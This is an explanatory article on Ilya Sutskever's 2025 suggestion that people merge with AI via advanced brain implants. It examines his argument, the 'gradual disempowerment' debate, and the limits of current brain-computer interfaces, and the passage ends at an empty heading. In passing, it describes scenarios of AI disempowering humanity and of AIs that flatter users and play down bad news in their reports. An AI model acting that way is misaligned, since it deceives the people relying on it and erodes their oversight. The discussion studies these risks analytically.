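# Ilya Sutskever on people becoming part-AI as a long-run answer to superintelligence

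## What did Sutskever say about people becoming part-AI, and how firmly?

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded the AI companies OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence. In an interview published on 25 November 2025, he suggested that people could keep a role in a world run by very powerful AI by connecting their brains to it through an advanced implant. He said twice that he did not like this solution, but then called it the answer. The idea of merging people with machines predates his remark, and Elon Musk has promoted it for years. Sutskever's version drew notice partly because he helped build the technology that worries him.

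Sutskever grew up in Jerusalem from the age of five and later studied at the University of Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units). In 2012 he, Hinton and another student, Alex Krizhevsky, built AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier software and helped start the current AI boom. According to Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Google bought Hinton's small research company in 2013 and Sutskever went with it, then left in 2015 to help found OpenAI, which went on to make ChatGPT. He was OpenAI's chief scientist until May 2024, when he left the company, six months after playing a leading role in the brief removal of its chief executive (Metz, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, 2024). A month later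 he started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Sutskever distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would only match people (Mollman 2023, *Who is Ilya Sutskever*). Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals and values its makers intend. In July 2023 Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike announced an OpenAI project to align superintelligence, and warned that unaligned superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". Sutskever's favourite evidence that a weaker being can have a stronger one on its side is the human baby, whose parents are far cleverer than it is and care deeply about its welfare (TIME, *Ilya Sutskever*).

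A brain–computer interface is a device that reads signals from the nervous system, sends signals into it, or both. Musk founded the best-known company in the field, Neuralink, in 2016. In *The Merge*, Vance profiles its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, whose implant lets him move a cursor by thought. Sutskever used "Neuralink++" as a nickname for an imagined device far beyond this, and he gave no specification. In several programming languages, two plus signs after a quantity raise it by one, so the name suggests a more advanced successor to Neuralink.

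### The interview of November 2025

Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* lasts more than an hour and a half and has a published transcript. The passage on merging takes up less than three minutes, from about 01:07:58 to 01:10:47.

Earlier in the discussion of alignment, Sutskever had argued that companies should try to build AI that cares about sentient life, meaning any being that can feel, because this might be easier than building AI that cares about humans alone. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so the goal might do little to keep humans in control. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion. He added that capping the power of the strongest superintelligence would help with many such worries, though he was not sure how to do it.

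Patel then asked what it would look like for AI to go well. He pictured many AIs running on continent-sized computing clusters (an image Sutskever had used a few minutes before). He asked how dangerous that would be, and how people could make it less dangerous while protecting "an equilibrium" in a world that might also contain misaligned AIs and bad actors.

Sutskever first said that, in the nearer future, he could see things going well, "at least for quite some time", if the first several of these very powerful systems cared for sentient life. He stressed that somebody would still have to achieve this. He then asked how one gets an equilibrium, Patel's word, in the long run. He said there was an answer to that as well, but before giving it he said, "I don't like this answer, but it needs to be considered."

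Sutskever then described two arrangements that he thought would not last. The first was a high income for everyone, which might work in the short term, but he said governments and political structures eventually fail and are replaced. In the second, each person might have an AI that followed their instructions, earned money for them and argued for their interests in politics. The person would only read its reports and tell it to continue. Sutskever said that person would be "no longer a participant", and he called this a precarious position.

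Sutskever then made the proposal, after a second warning: "I don't like this solution, but it is a solution." People would become part-AI "with some kind of Neuralink++". The AI's understanding would pass to the person "wholesale", so the person would be fully involved in any situation the AI was in. He finished by saying, "I think this is the answer to the equilibrium."

Patel did not follow up on this, the most quoted part of Sutskever's answer. His next remark was about human emotions, and whether their hold over modern people counts as a success for alignment by evolution.

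Sutskever hedges in three ways. He says twice that he does not like the idea. He says that it "needs to be considered", which could also be said of a proposal that is later rejected. And he calls it "a solution", which leaves room for others. But right after saying "it is a solution", he says "The solution is", and in his last sentence he calls it "the answer". He was speaking unscripted, so the change from "a" to "the" may not mean much. Still, he had just criticized the alternatives he mentioned, and he offered no other long-run solution.

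Most of Sutskever's hedging concerns whether he likes the idea, and only a little of it concerns whether the idea would work. On the most natural reading, he thinks merging would produce a lasting arrangement between people and powerful AI, and is unhappy about it. His "I think" softens the claim slightly. He stated it as a condition, that the solution is *if* people become part-AI, and expressed no confidence either way about whether anyone could build the implant.

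He also assumed that the long run would come after a period in which the first very powerful systems already care about sentient life. He did not offer the implant as a way of making a hostile AI safe, though a reader who sees only the closing line could easily think he did.

In his answer, Sutskever does not say why he dislikes the idea, when it might happen, how the device would work, who would make it or whether people could refuse it. Later in the interview he gives a forecast of 5 to 20 years, but it is for AI that learns as well as a person and goes on to become superhuman, not for implants.

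SSI's plan, as far as Sutskever described one, does not involve merging people with AI. Within about ten minutes of the remark, Patel asked him twice what the company would do differently from its rivals. Sutskever talked about promising ideas on generalisation, which is how well a system applies its learning to new situations, and about SSI's own technical approach. He expected all the companies to converge eventually on similar aims, wanting the first real superintelligence to be aligned and to care for sentient life, or for people, or to be democratic, or some mixture of these. He did not mention implants in either reply. Earlier he had said that his growing belief in releasing AI gradually might influence the company's plans, but he said nothing similar about Neuralink++.

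### What he said in 2023

Sutskever had talked about becoming part AI at least twice before, in a noticeably different mood.

The first occasion was a 2023 interview with Patel, when Sutskever was still at OpenAI. Patel asked whether he would be satisfied living in what amounted to an "AI retirement home", and what he would do once AGI had arrived. Sutskever called the question tricky and wondered where people would find meaning. He suggested that people might become more enlightened by talking to an AGI, as they might by talking to the best meditation teacher in history. But he worried that the world would change so much that people would find it very hard to understand exactly what was happening "and how to really contribute". He thought some people would therefore choose to become part AI, to expand their minds and understanding and to help solve the hardest problems society would then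 face.

Patel asked whether he would do it himself. "It is very tempting," he replied.

The second occasion was a long interview with Will Douglas Heaven in MIT Technology Review, published on 26 October 2023. According to the translation in Wallstreetcn's *OpenOpenAI's Chief Scientist* (2023), Heaven thought they had finished when Sutskever raised the subject himself. Sutskever asked what would come after the problem of rogue AI had been solved, and whether a world of smarter AIs would have room for human beings. One possibility, he said, was that "many people will choose to become part AI". He acknowledged that this might sound crazy by today's standards but said it would not by future ones.

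Business Today's *OpenAI cofounder says humans might become part AI when superintelligent machines rise* (2023) quotes Sutskever as expecting "only the most daring, adventurous people" to try becoming part-AI at first. He added, "Maybe others will follow. Or not."

Heaven asked whether he would become part-AI himself. Business Today's summary said he might be one of the first people to merge, but his quoted answer was less definite. CoinMarketCap's *Blurring the Lines to OpenAI's Vision of a Future* quotes him as saying "I don't know", then that he thinks about it, and then "The true answer is: Maybe." The translated version also has him describing merger as a way for humans to keep up with the times. The English reports don't quote him saying this, so it is a poor basis for any claim about his motives.

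### What changed and what did not

In 2023 Sutskever described merging as something individuals might choose, but in 2025 he described it as what it would take for an arrangement between people and powerful AI to last. This is the largest difference between the statements, and it is easy to miss because he used the phrase "part AI" in both years. His 2023 forecast was about "some people" in one interview and "many people" in the other, and he left open whether the rest would ever follow. He told Patel that the benefit would be a larger mind that could tackle larger problems. In 2025 he spoke only of "people". He did not say that everybody would have to merge, or how many would be enough, but his account of how people in general remain participants requires more than a few volunteers.

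His tone also changed, from "very tempting" through "maybe" to "I don't like this solution". He may have cooled on the idea, but he was also answering different questions. In 2023 both interviewers asked whether he would do it himself. In 2025 Patel asked how the world as a whole could stay safe, and nobody asked Sutskever about his own brain. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can be tempted to become part-AI and still dislike a future in which people need to do so in order to matter. Sutskever has not explained the difference. Elsewhere in the 2025 interview he says he has changed his mind over the past year about showing AI to the public in stages, but he doesn't say he has changed his mind about merging.

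Sutskever's underlying worry was much the same in 2023 and 2025. In 2023 he described a person who cannot tell what is happening or how to contribute, much like the person in 2025 who reads the AI's report and says "keep it up". He also said in both years that "change is the only constant", crediting the Buddhists in 2025 and using the line in 2023 when Patel asked him about the year 3000. In that 2023 reply he added that he would find it "very unexciting" if governments simply ran society as an AGI told them to, and that he would much rather people stayed free to make their own mistakes. He already cared about people having a hand in events as well as living comfortably.

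Sutskever also brought up merging with AI at the same point in October 2023 as in 2025. Both times, he first supposed that the danger of rogue AI had been dealt with, then offered merging as an answer to what people would do next.

Sutskever appears to have said nothing more about merging in public during 2026, which is consistent with how little his company, SSI, makes public. In August, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 observed in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that SSI had published no research in its two years, and that for a long time the closest thing to a product description had been a handful of interviews with its founder. The same week, Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) that the company had raised $7 billion and might be about to show its first product. The three minutes with Patel are therefore his latest known comments on the subject,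 and his reasoning has to be reconstructed from them.

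## What problem would merging solve, and does the argument hold?

Sutskever presented merging as the answer to the political problem of how people can keep a say in events once AI does nearly everything better than they do. He left out some steps. With those filled in, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. The first several very powerful AIs care for sentient life, so things go well for quite some time.
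2. AI does most of the work, and a high income for everyone keeps people comfortable.
3. Some government has to keep paying that income, and governments have a "shelf life".
4. People therefore need a hold on events that will outlast any particular government.
5. A personal AI agent could earn and lobby for each person, but someone who only reads its reports is no longer a participant, and that is a precarious position.
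6. If an implant passes the AI's understanding to the person "wholesale", the person becomes a participant again.
7. So merging gives people and powerful AI an arrangement that lasts.

Sutskever did not state the fourth step, or the part of the third about who pays, but without them it is hard to see why someone with a high income should care how long governments last.

He also never explained why a person who only reads reports is in a precarious position. He told Patel that a personal AI agent for everyone would be good if people could maintain the arrangement indefinitely, so his doubt seems to be about how long it would last. The most likely reason is that people who don't follow what an agent does for them can't tell when its work gets worse. His worry in 2023 about where people would find meaning doesn't explain why the arrangement would end, because people can live without meaning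 for a very long time.

### What has to go right first

The argument starts from AI that already cares for sentient life, and Sutskever gave a reason to think companies could build it. He expects advanced AI to be sentient itself. He said people model others with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves because that is the most efficient way, and he thinks empathy grows out of this. As evidence, he mentioned mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same thing, and human empathy for animals. A sentient AI might come to care about other sentient beings in the same way.

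Patel objected that most sentient beings would be AIs, numbering in the trillions and eventually quadrillions. Today's roughly 8 billion people would make up less than 1 per cent of the total alongside one trillion sentient AIs, and about 8 in every million alongside one quadrillion. An AI that gave every sentient being equal weight could sincerely care for people and still settle nearly every conflict in favour of other AIs.

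This objection depends on AIs being sentient, but so does Sutskever's reason for thinking the goal is achievable. If they aren't, Patel's trillions of AIs shouldn't be counted among sentient beings, and the argument from shared circuits starts from a false premise. Sutskever did not insist on this particular goal, and wanted companies to have a short list of similar ideas ready for when they need one.

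Sutskever's other proposal was to cap the power of the strongest superintelligence. He feared that a powerful enough system might pursue even a sensible goal, such as care for sentient life, so single-mindedly that people would not like the results. Soon after suggesting the cap, he spoke more vaguely of restraining such systems or reaching "some kind of agreement or something". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have since called for agreed limits too. Sutskever also wondered whether companies should avoid building AI that chases a reward in the usual way. He pointed out that people tire of one reward and go after another, and that the designers of the American government deliberately set its three branches against each other.

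Merging comes after all this. If the early systems were hostile, implants would make things worse by giving them a route into people's brains. If they looked after people reliably and forever, people might not need implants for their security. Merging is for the cases in between, where AI has not seized power and mostly does what people ask, but people may still lose control of events over the years.

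### Comfortable people without influence

Ten months before the interview, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any AI trying to take it from them.

Kulveit and colleagues say that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and they can't run without people's work and thought, so those in charge have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may well matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. If AI does the work, most of that money goes elsewhere, and people lose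 the bargaining power that came with it.

The closest existing example Kulveit and colleagues give is the rentier state, which lives off something like oil instead of taxing its citizens, so its rulers can give them less attention. A state that lived off taxes on AI profits could go the same way. This supports Sutskever's doubt about universal high income better than his own remark about shelf life does. Many changes in government are harmless or welcome, but Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect change for the worse. A government that provides everybody's income has power over them, and they lose the leverage they had from funding it.

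People might stay rich throughout, a milder outcome that the paper calls "relative disempowerment". In that case, the economy booms, people live on capital or state payments, and fewer and fewer decisions depend on what they want. The person in Sutskever's example lives much like this.

The two accounts differ over the cause, though, which affects the remedy. Sutskever objects that people no longer take part in what their AI does, while Kulveit and colleagues worry that nobody needs them to. With an implant, a person could know everything the AI was doing and still be unnecessary. One remedy suggested in the paper is AI delegates that advocate for people's interests and can keep pace with the competition, which is almost the same as the personal AI agent that Sutskever finds precarious. Kulveit and colleagues do not suggest merging, and they warn that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

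An informal published reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes much of this for well-aligned AI. Wages would disappear, but some people would still own capital, which AIs could invest for them, and governments could tax AI earnings at more than 50%. If everyone had an AI to represent their political interests, that might fix many oversight problems. The reply also gives reasons to doubt that handing over decisions is bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and insisting on human decisions when a better-motivated and more capable AI is available might be like leaving important decisions to a ten-year-old.

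On this view, the person in Sutskever's example who reads an AI's reports could be in a good position, because what matters is that decisions suit people, whether or not people make them. The reply even includes a scenario in which leaders wait in a bunker during ferocious competition above, then come out and take control of whatever their AI delegates have won.

Going into that bunker would take a lot of trust. The reply makes a persuasive case that people could keep an income, but even by its account, only a small fraction of them would own much capital, and an extreme concentration of power in a few human hands is far more likely than everyone losing out. It also describes how things could go wrong even if AIs never seek power. People come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down bad news, and companies sell them what they prefer. Someone whose only link to events is a written report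 would be especially easy to fool.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that the people in *Gradual Disempowerment* hardly fight back. Every feedback loop in the scenario makes matters worse, whereas in history people have reinterpreted new technologies, organised against them and sometimes changed their course. The same criticism applies to Sutskever's example, in which the person reading the agent's report says "Great, keep it up". A real person might join a protest party or fire the agent. Still, people can only resist what they notice, and an implant might help them notice it.

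### Understanding and influence

Sutskever claims that people would understand whatever the AI understands, but it doesn't follow that they would be fully involved in its situation. A spectator who understood a chess game exactly as the world champion does would still be unable to move a piece. In Sutskever's account, information passes only from the AI to the person. For the person to have influence, information also has to pass from them to the AI, and the AI has to act on it in time.

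A more charitable reading is that the personal AI agent in Sutskever's example already obeys its owner, so the owner has authority and lacks only the understanding to use it well. An implant that supplied this understanding, if any could, would let the merged person spot and reject a misleading report, or a legal and profitable deal that they would hate. On this reading, understanding does lead to influence, provided that the AI keeps obeying after the merger.

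"Part-AI" could also have a stronger meaning, that the person and the AI become a single mind and it no longer makes sense to ask which influences the other. Then it matters whose wants that mind has. If the AI does nearly all the thinking, and its conclusions feel to the person like their own, the person may agree with everything. It would be hard to tell from outside, and maybe from inside, whether the person was directing the AI or just agreeing with it.

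The next exchange in the interview is relevant here, though neither man made the connection. Patel described how the brainstem, an old and simple part of the brain, seems to set goals for the much cleverer cortex. The brainstem supplies a drive to mate with somebody successful, and the cortex works out what success means in the modern world. This suggests that a simple part can steer a cleverer one, at least sometimes. Merged people would want the same arrangement, with the human brain setting the goals and the AI working out how to reach them.

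Unfortunately, nobody seems to know how evolution did this. Sutskever said he found it mysterious that evolution could build in a desire as abstract as wanting to be in good standing with other people. He speculated that evolution picks out particular locations in the cortex and makes people care about whatever happens there, but he rejected the idea because people who lose half their brain in childhood still have all the usual regions in the remaining half. Engineers who wanted to give the human part of a merged mind lasting control over the AI part would have evolution's example but wouldn't know how to copy it.

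### Whether it would last

Both men used "equilibrium" loosely, to mean a state of affairs that lasts. The word has a stricter meaning in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An arrangement is an equilibrium in that sense if no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Merging would qualify only if nobody could gain by removing the human part.

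They might gain a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that a merged pair needs one second of human thought for each decision, while an AI on its own needs a hundredth of a second. In an hour, the pair can make 3,600 decisions and the AI can make 360,000. This comparison assumes that their decisions are equally good, and the pair could still do better if the second of human thought improved each decision enough. But Sutskever has in mind a world where AI far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, so it is not obvious what that second would add.

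Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that let AI decide, and possibly to become unable to compete. Merging people with AI so that a person takes part in every decision would be about the strictest oversight possible, so it could put companies at the same disadvantage.

AI could have an advantage over people besides speed. Earlier in the interview, Patel pointed out that copies of one AI could work in every job in the economy at once and then pool what each had learned, which people can't do because they can't merge their minds with one another. The AI halves of merged pairs might pool their learning too, but each pair would still contain a human brain that nobody can copy.

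Sutskever has a partial answer, though he gave it to a different question. When Patel asked what a research company would gain from a million copies of Sutskever, he said the returns would diminish because research needs people who think differently. Merged people would at least differ from one another. But Sutskever also suggested that AI agents working on the same problem would try to differ from their rivals. If they did, a company could get that variety without humans.

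Suppose, for example, that two rival companies run by merged pairs each earn 10 a year. If one drops its humans, it earns 15 and its rival falls to 4. If both do, they earn 8 each. Dropping the humans pays better whatever the rival does (15 instead of 10, or 8 instead of 4), so both companies drop them and end up earning less than they did at the start. The equilibrium, in the strict sense, is the state in which neither company has humans.

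The companies would meet again every year, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that repeated dealings allow stable cooperation. Suppose each company keeps its humans until the other drops theirs, and then drops its own for good. A company that moves first gains 5 that year and loses 2 every year afterwards. Staying merged is the better choice for a company that values next year's money at least five-sevenths as highly as this year's, as many would. But this works only if each company can see what the other is doing. The reply's argument concerns a handful of national leaders and heads of AI companies, and cooperation among thousands of firms, some of them secretive, would be much harder.

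Competition would also affect the merged people themselves. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), as Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, describes an economy of human minds copied onto computers, where they run too fast for ordinary people to compete with them. Even there, competition fills the world mostly with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals. Merged people could face similar pressure to gradually reduce their human part.

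One way to ease the pressure is for people to take part only in the decisions that matter. If the pair in the example stops for a second of human thought once in every thousand decisions, and the AI handles the rest at its own speed, the pair makes about 328,000 decisions an hour, only 9 per cent fewer than the AI alone. With one stop in every ten thousand, the loss is about 1 per cent. Many companies could accept that, especially if the human occasionally prevented an expensive mistake.

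In practice, though, the AI would mostly choose which decisions to bring to the person, because checking an hour of its work at one second per decision would take 100 hours. The person would then depend on its judgment about what was worth their attention, much as the report reader depends on what the agent puts in the report. They would still be better off than the report reader, since they would make about 300 real decisions an hour and understand each one, but they would be much less than "fully" involved.

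Alternatively, governments could restrict AI that isn't merged with a human. They might reserve certain jobs for merged pairs, or tax unmerged AI until its advantage disappeared. Sutskever's cap could also help, although he didn't connect it with merging. If the strongest permitted AI were no more capable than a merged person, companies would gain less by removing the human.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more reason companies have to evade it, and countries that refuse to adopt it may end up with the most powerful economies. A follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, adds that relying on one social system to fix another puts more strain on whichever system finally has to keep people in power. For limits on AI, that system would be government, and Sutskever turned to merging partly because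 governments don't last.

Merged people might be unusually good at enforcing such rules, since they would understand the systems they were policing. Ordinary inspectors would have to rely on an AI's account of what it was doing, or on another AI's. So merging could make the rules last longer, but the rules would still be what kept companies from dropping their humans.

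## Could a brain implant carry an AI's understanding into a person?

So far the argument has assumed that somebody can build the implant. To carry an AI's understanding into a person "wholesale", a device would have to write abstract content into the brain, such as the reasons for choosing one contract over another, fast enough to follow an AI at work. No existing implant does this. The best-known ones, including Neuralink's, read brain activity and turn it into commands for a computer. Implants that write to the nervous system mostly produce sensations, such as sound or light.

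### Reading

Neuralink said on 25 November 2026 that it had worked with more than 30 participants. Reuters had reported 21 in January and 12 the previous September. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) describes a robot that inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the brain and software that interprets the activity that goes with intended movements. The implant is still experimental, but the US Food and Drug Administration has let the company start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support a request to sell the device. Some people with ALS, a disease that attacks the nerve cells behind voluntary movement, may be eligible.

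Engineers measure control in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In 2017, three volunteers in a Stanford study reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), a Neuralink participant named Nick passed 10 bits per second within his first week, and able-bodied people manage 8 to 10 with a mouse. Nick also used his implant to feed himself with a robotic arm.

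These figures depend on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports only about 5 to 6 bits per second for a mouse and less than 0.5 for Brainfingers, which needs no surgery.

Implants can also read attempted typing. The faster of two participants in a 2026 study typed 22 words a minute by trying to move paralysed fingers, with a word error rate of 1.6 per cent. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes the system. People of a similar age text at about 27 words a minute, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts*. Neuralink is running a separate trial on decoding speech.

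All this could change a paralysed person's life, but it would do little for the person Sutskever describes, who reads reports from their AI. Being able to move a cursor a hundred times faster would not tell them any more about what the AI was doing.

### Writing

One of the best results for writing information into the nervous system comes from PRIMA, a retinal implant for people with geographic atrophy, an advanced eye disease that destroys central vision. *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer, Muqit and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that compared the sight of 38 people at several European centres before and after they received the implant. The trial had no separate control group, and the participants knew they had the implant.

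Of the 32 people assessed after a year, 26 had a clinically meaningful improvement and 27 could use the system to read letters, numbers or words. The average gain was about 25 letters, and the largest was 59. The trial also recorded 26 serious adverse events in 19 people, mostly early on. Science Corporation, which is developing PRIMA, helped pay for the study.

The chip is 2 millimetres wide and has 378 electrodes. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and the glasses project it onto the chip in infrared light. The chip then stimulates bipolar cells, the next layer of the retina after the light-sensitive cells that have died.

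Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who now works on PRIMA at Science, explained this choice in an interview, *Can The Brain Merge With Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). A healthy retina has about 150 million light-sensitive cells, which feed 100 million bipolar cells, which feed only 1.5 million optic nerve cells. PRIMA works before that last compression, so it can lay out a picture point by point and leave the rest to the patient's visual system. By the optic nerve, the signals already represent things like edges and relative motion, and Hodak says nobody knows how to write them. Stimulating the visual cortex directly produces flashes of light but no structured image.

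Neuralink wants to try implants in the visual cortex. Its *Clinical Trials* page lists a human vision trial as "upcoming" and an implant in a blind cat called Kaya as a milestone.

An AI's understanding of a contract would be even harder to carry into a person, because there is no picture to project and the brain has no existing pathway for an AI's thoughts that an implant could repair.

### Ten bits per second

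Musk has blamed low bandwidth, meaning that information can pass only slowly between people and computers. Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the limit is inside the brain.

They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist writes 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. As the pair told The Transmitter, the typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and picking one of 1,000 possibilities takes about 10 bits.

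Finger speed might limit the typist, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perceiving from moving. One champion inspected a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. Specifying one arrangement of the cube takes about 65 bits, so he took it in at about 11.8 bits per second.

The senses collect far more information than behaviour uses. The colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and behaviour uses roughly one bit in every 100 million. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

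Ten bits per second is a rough figure. Their own survey gives 28 to 45 for reading, and *Vision* (2025) puts visual recognition at about 40. The rate also depends on what one counts. Speech carries about 39 bits per second by its sounds but only about 13 by its words, according to estimates cited in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). But even if the true rate were ten times higher, the gap would still be a factor of 10 million instead of 100 million.

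Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, had a more basic criticism. He told the New York Times (Zimmer, 2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. An implant might conceivably use some of the unconscious capacity to give people hunches, but a person acting on hunches they can't explain would hardly understand what was happening.

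Matt Angle heads the implant maker Paradromics, so he has a commercial interest in high-capacity devices. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he objects that reading even a slow decision takes detailed recording, just as a speed camera needs many pixels to capture a short number plate. He also says experience is much richer than the decisions that come out of it, and that reading about the Grand Canyon is no substitute for seeing it. These are good reasons to build better implants, especially for people who have lost their sight or movement. But they don't show that an implant would speed up thought, and Angle himself thinks more sensory input is unlikely to do so.

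Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes the hardware's capacity from the amount of information a person can use. Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second for its device, but that is a hardware benchmark, and nobody has controlled anything at that speed. Jiang expects better interfaces to bring real gains at first, then sharply diminishing returns. Jiang also notes that all existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of thought remains possible.

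Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, is more pessimistic. He told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

Bandwidth is a bottleneck for a paralysed person, who can form intentions much faster than they can express them. It probably isn't the main bottleneck for a healthy person trying to follow an AI, because their eyes already deliver far more information than the person can use.

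### A day of an agent's work

Suppose an AI agent writes a million words of reasoning in a day. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 67 hours to read that. Someone who read for eight hours a day would get through 120,000 words, so one agent would write about eight times as much as they could read, and a hundred agents about 800 times as much.

The person spends nearly all of the 67 hours making sense of the words, and almost none of it getting them into their head. At five bits a word, as in the typing example, the agent's output comes to 5 million bits. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at up to 100 million bits per second, which could carry the whole day's work in a twentieth of a second.

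Nobody needs to read every word, since much of the reasoning might be dead ends. A 10,000-word summary would take 40 minutes to read, but if the AI writes it, the person is back to reading the AI's reports.

If an implant let people understand ten times as fast as they read, they could follow one agent in under seven hours. A hundred agents would still work about 80 times faster than people could follow, and would be doing a hundred different things at once. People seem able to pursue only one train of thought at a time, and neuroscientists don't know why. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one, although considering them in parallel would give a player a powerful advantage.

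The brain must also fit new material into what it already contains. Jiang argues that copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another wouldn't transfer the skill, because the pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, hearing and past practice. He leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract ideas into the brain. These might be easier to transfer because they don't depend on the body, but understanding them still requires knowing other ideas. For example, someone who has never studied calculus won't understand a calculus proof just because they receive its conclusion faster.

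### A translation, or a third hemisphere

Even with perfect hardware, engineers wouldn't know what signals to send to the brain. An AI model represents an idea as a pattern of numbers, while a person represents it in the activity of neurons, which differs from one brain to the next. Nobody knows how to translate between the two.

Hodak thinks AI models and brains may have more in common than people expect. He says AI models with different designs and training data converge on the same representations, and that these look a lot like what neuroscientists find in the brain. If so, engineers might only have to match two similar sets of representations. Angle also suggests that there may be places between the senses and the decision-making parts of the brain where a fairly small amount of data could produce a rich experience.

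That would make a translation plausible, but engineers would still have to find the map in each person's brain and stimulate it precisely. A superintelligence would presumably also have some ideas that no human has ever had, and nothing in the brain would match them.

Hodak's more radical proposal is to enlarge the mind. Each half of the brain handles one half of the visual field, yet people experience a single scene. The binding problem is the question of how separate brain activity becomes one experience, and Hodak says it involves physics that nobody yet understands. He thinks that if scientists solved it, they could add a "third hemisphere" and change where a person begins and ends.

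This is much closer to becoming part-AI than a faster connection would be. It might also avoid the limit of 10 bits per second, which applies to human brains as they are now. Hodak said it would probably not happen next year but "within the next decade". That seems very optimistic for something that depends on unknown physics, and he did not say what experiment would show that scientists had succeeded. He was more cautious about who would use such devices, and found it hard to imagine healthy 30-year-olds having serious brain surgery soon.

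### How the gaps might close

The need for surgery is at least an engineering problem. Subsense, a Californian start-up, wants to avoid opening the skull by sending charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose, then using a cap with magnetic coils to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. The cap it showed in September was a mock-up that didn't work. If the method works, many more people might accept a brain interface, but Subsense would still need to know which neurons to stimulate to convey an idea.

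Other engineering problems include noisy signals, recordings that deteriorate over time, and difficulty stimulating many places at once. In Neuralink's second patient, only 39 per cent of the electrodes worked. Some of these problems have plausible fixes. Holz, lead author of the PRIMA trial, writes in Modern Retina (2026) that surgeons could replace the chip with a sharper version or put several side by side.

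It is harder to predict when the scientific problems will be solved. Researchers don't know how to write an abstract idea into a brain, how brain activity becomes a single experience, or why people can't think many thoughts in parallel. Better electrodes would help them study all three questions, but might not be enough to answer them.

AI-driven research could speed up both kinds of work. The typing system already uses an AI model to predict letters from brain activity, and similar models could search for a translation between AI systems and brains. In Sutskever's scenario, very powerful AI comes before the implant, so the AI could help invent it. Some of the work would still be slow however capable the AI was, because its theories would need testing in living people, few of whom have implants. The PRIMA researchers, for example, had to wait a year for their main result. AI could reduce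 the number of trials by choosing better ones, but it couldn't make patients heal much faster.

The engineering gaps could close much sooner than today's pace suggests, while the scientific ones could take a few years or many decades. If the brain's structure limits people to following one train of thought, even a perfect translation wouldn't let them follow a hundred agents, and engineers would have to change the brain as well as connect to it.

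## What do supporters and critics of merging say?

Few named writers seem to have answered Sutskever's remark directly. Patel moved on to evolution and emotions. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), which a member of the Effective Altruism Forum posted the day the interview came out, discusses his views on scaling, generalisation and emotion at length but doesn't mention merging. The writer complained about Sutskever's "seat-of-the-pants theorizing" on minds and brains, such as his assumption in a 2024 talk that an artificial neuron does the same computing as a biological one. The writer didn't extend this complaint to his claim that an implant could pass on understanding "wholesale", though it would fit.

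Most of the debate is therefore about merging in general, and it began long before anyone had heard of Neuralink++.

### Why other people want to merge

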